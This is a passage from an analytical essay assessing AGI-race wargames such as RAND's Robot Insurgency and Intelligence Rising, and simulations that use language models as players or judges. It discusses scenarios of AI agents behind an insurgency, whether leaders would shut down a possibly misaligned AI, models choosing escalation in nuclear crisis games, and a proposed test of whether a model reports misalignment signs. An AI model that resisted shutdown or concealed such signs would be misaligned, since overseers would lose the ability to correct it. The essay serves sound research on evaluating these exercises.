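The organisers' views are likely to matter most in the choice of subject. The people behind Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project were worried about misalignment before they designed anything. Donors to the RAND centre behind Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that they did. But a sceptic of AI risk might have written a different crisis, such as one in which the president shuts down America's best AI over a false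 alarm and China takes the lead. Playing both scenarios would show whether officials can tell when to shut down an AI, as well as whether they are willing to.

Defenders can fairly reply that other methods share many of these weaknesses. Historians have no past race to AGI to study, surveys often consult the same experts, and somebody has to choose the payoffs in a mathematical model. Smith and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AGI is no reason to put off analysing it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that scenario planning helped the oil company Royal Dutch Shell get through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Such planning prepares people for plausible futures without claiming that they are likely, which is a good defence of the AGI exercises as preparation. Shell's success is weaker evidence that preparation usually works, since people remember Shell and forget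 the companies whose scenarios missed the crisis.

War Room's *Wargaming for Catastrophe* sets a stricter standard. It argues that advocates haven't clearly shown what wargames add to a government's existing planning tools for non-military catastrophes, whether in speed, quality or cost. RAND could test this by giving some officials the Robot Insurgency briefing as a document and two hours to list what the government lacks. If their lists matched the players', the role-play would have added little.

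### What players learn

The evidence that players learn from these exercises is mostly testimony, such as Adler's account of how playing the AI changed his thinking. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising say they have become much more worried about a war over AI and swing between optimism and pessimism about the outcome, but these are their own beliefs, not the players'. An evaluation of the players was still forthcoming when they wrote their study.

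In Robot Insurgency, notetakers recorded what players said, and RAND analysts later identified the judgements that were central to the discussion. At the end, the facilitator also asked players to reassess their earlier advice. By then they knew that AI agents were responsible, so any change of mind might reflect only that knowledge. Smith and colleagues describe no survey of players' beliefs before and after the game.

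Games may give people stronger insights than reading does, as some defenders of gaming argue, because they affect people more like real experience. But a vivid experience can teach a wrong lesson just as well. A player who sees the world end on a bad dice roll may raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to 30%, although the roll is no evidence about real AI. A survey would record this as a large effect, and an organiser who wanted to convey urgency might be pleased with it.

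It would be more useful to test what an exercise can teach. Organisers could ask officials who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, and how they would reach their Chinese counterparts if the telephone network was unsafe. They could ask these questions before the game, straight after it and six months later, and compare the answers with those of officials who had only read the briefing. They could also check whether any department later wrote the plans its officials had said they needed.

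### Language models as players

Replacing people with language models would solve the problem of small samples. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which AI, people or both can carry out every stage of a text-based game, from preparing the scenario to analysing the results. Earlier automated wargames had mostly used a fixed set of moves. With models as players, organisers could run one game 1,000 times and measure how often an outcome occurred to within about three percentage points. But the result would describe how those models play that game, and would not show whether governments behave the same way.

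An open-source simulation from 2026 models the AGI race as a competition between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek for computing power, money and influence. Each company's own model plays that company. The companies operate under the American or Chinese government, which the simulation represents as a set of resources and values. Each turn represents a year. The players exchange short messages, then each submits up to two actions without seeing the others' choices. For example, they can buy chips, lobby their government or damage a competitor's reputation. Panels of three models check that the moves are legal, score each company's behaviour and update the governments' values.

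The builders ran dozens of three-year games. News of a breakthrough in alignment made the companies more open, and partial nationalisation made them hoard resources. Games in which the players used the message channel ended with higher scores for the world's prosperity. The values of DeepSeek's model kept shifting toward transparency and democracy, and the builders couldn't explain why. No company finished with twice the runner-up's score, which was the builders' threshold for a dominant win.

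The scoring strongly influenced these results. The models acquired more chips and money when the builders gave more weight to resources, and they held back and sent more honest messages when the builders gave more weight to alignment. The companies were always truthful about their actions, so nobody could cheat on an agreement. The builders call their findings preliminary and want longer games that include deception and verifiable safety commitments.

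The simulation can show little about how a leader would act if it suspected its own AI. "Alignment" here is a score that judges give a company for its behavior, and no company builds a system that might turn against it. The list of actions doesn't include safety research or stopping. Thousands more runs would give very precise estimates of the effects of these rules, but none would show a company deciding whether to switch off a system like Agent-4.

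Small changes to the rules can have large effects. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) found that no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw in 21 simulated nuclear crises. League and Dawson's models, by contrast, found ways out of a border crisis, even after one country received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson had only a few runs, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. Likewise, if the instructions in a simulated AGI race tell a model to win, its decision to race may show only that it follows instructions.

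Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training text instead, because it contains a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and much less about calming a crisis. Models can also change their decisions when a crisis prompt is reworded or simply run again, according to research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). In another study it cites, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A thousand runs of one English prompt could therefore give a precise result that would not hold if the prompt were translated.

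Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargaming, since wargames are meant to study how people think. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, likewise listed human players among the defining features of a wargame. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are.

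Payne's own paper, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), makes a more limited case for these simulations, arguing that they could become a powerful tool if researchers can establish where models do and don't reason like people. That requires comparable games with human players. In one such comparison, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Researchers can't yet make this comparison for the final stage of an AGI race because there are too few well-documented human games.

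Models could also play alongside people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game about an Arctic crisis in which a model played Russia against 15 NATO attachés and senior military representatives. A model could similarly fill the empty Chinese seat in RAND's exercises, so that players who proposed a deal would at least get a reply. However, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites an evaluation, based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations. A model playing China might therefore reproduce what Western writers expect of China, which is already a weakness of the games with human players.

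The most sweeping objection comes from Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. When models both play the game and adjudicate it, their words determine what an actor attempts and also what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin names five ways this can fail, and each could affect a simulated AGI race:

- **Decision laundering.** An official who had already decided to race could present the choice as the result of 1,000 simulations.
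- **Adjudication opacity.** The model acting as judge might rule that a shutdown order had failed, and nobody could find out why.
- **Role collapse.** The models playing Washington and Beijing might stop behaving like rivals and start to reason alike, especially if they were copies of the same model.
- **Escalation through adjudication.** The players might make cautious moves that the judge kept turning into crises, for instance by treating a request for inspections as a threat.
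- **Failure of strategic imagination.** Models that had read AI 2027 might keep retelling it, so that 1,000 runs produced fewer new ideas than one afternoon with a dozen people.

Games with human players have some of these problems too. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising didn't all judge safety the same way, and a politician can cite a tabletop exercise as easily as a simulation to justify a decision. But people who doubt a ruling can question the facilitator, and a game with a dozen players doesn't look as scientific as a chart of 1,000 results.

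Matlin argues that no wargame involving language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that the game is safe to use for that purpose, backed by evidence others can check. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't be enough. Until a game has such a case, Matlin would use open-ended games to test the models, particularly any that might influence real decisions. In a game about an AGI race, testers could have a model advise the president, show it ambiguous signs that its own developer's newest AI was misaligned, and see whether it reported them.
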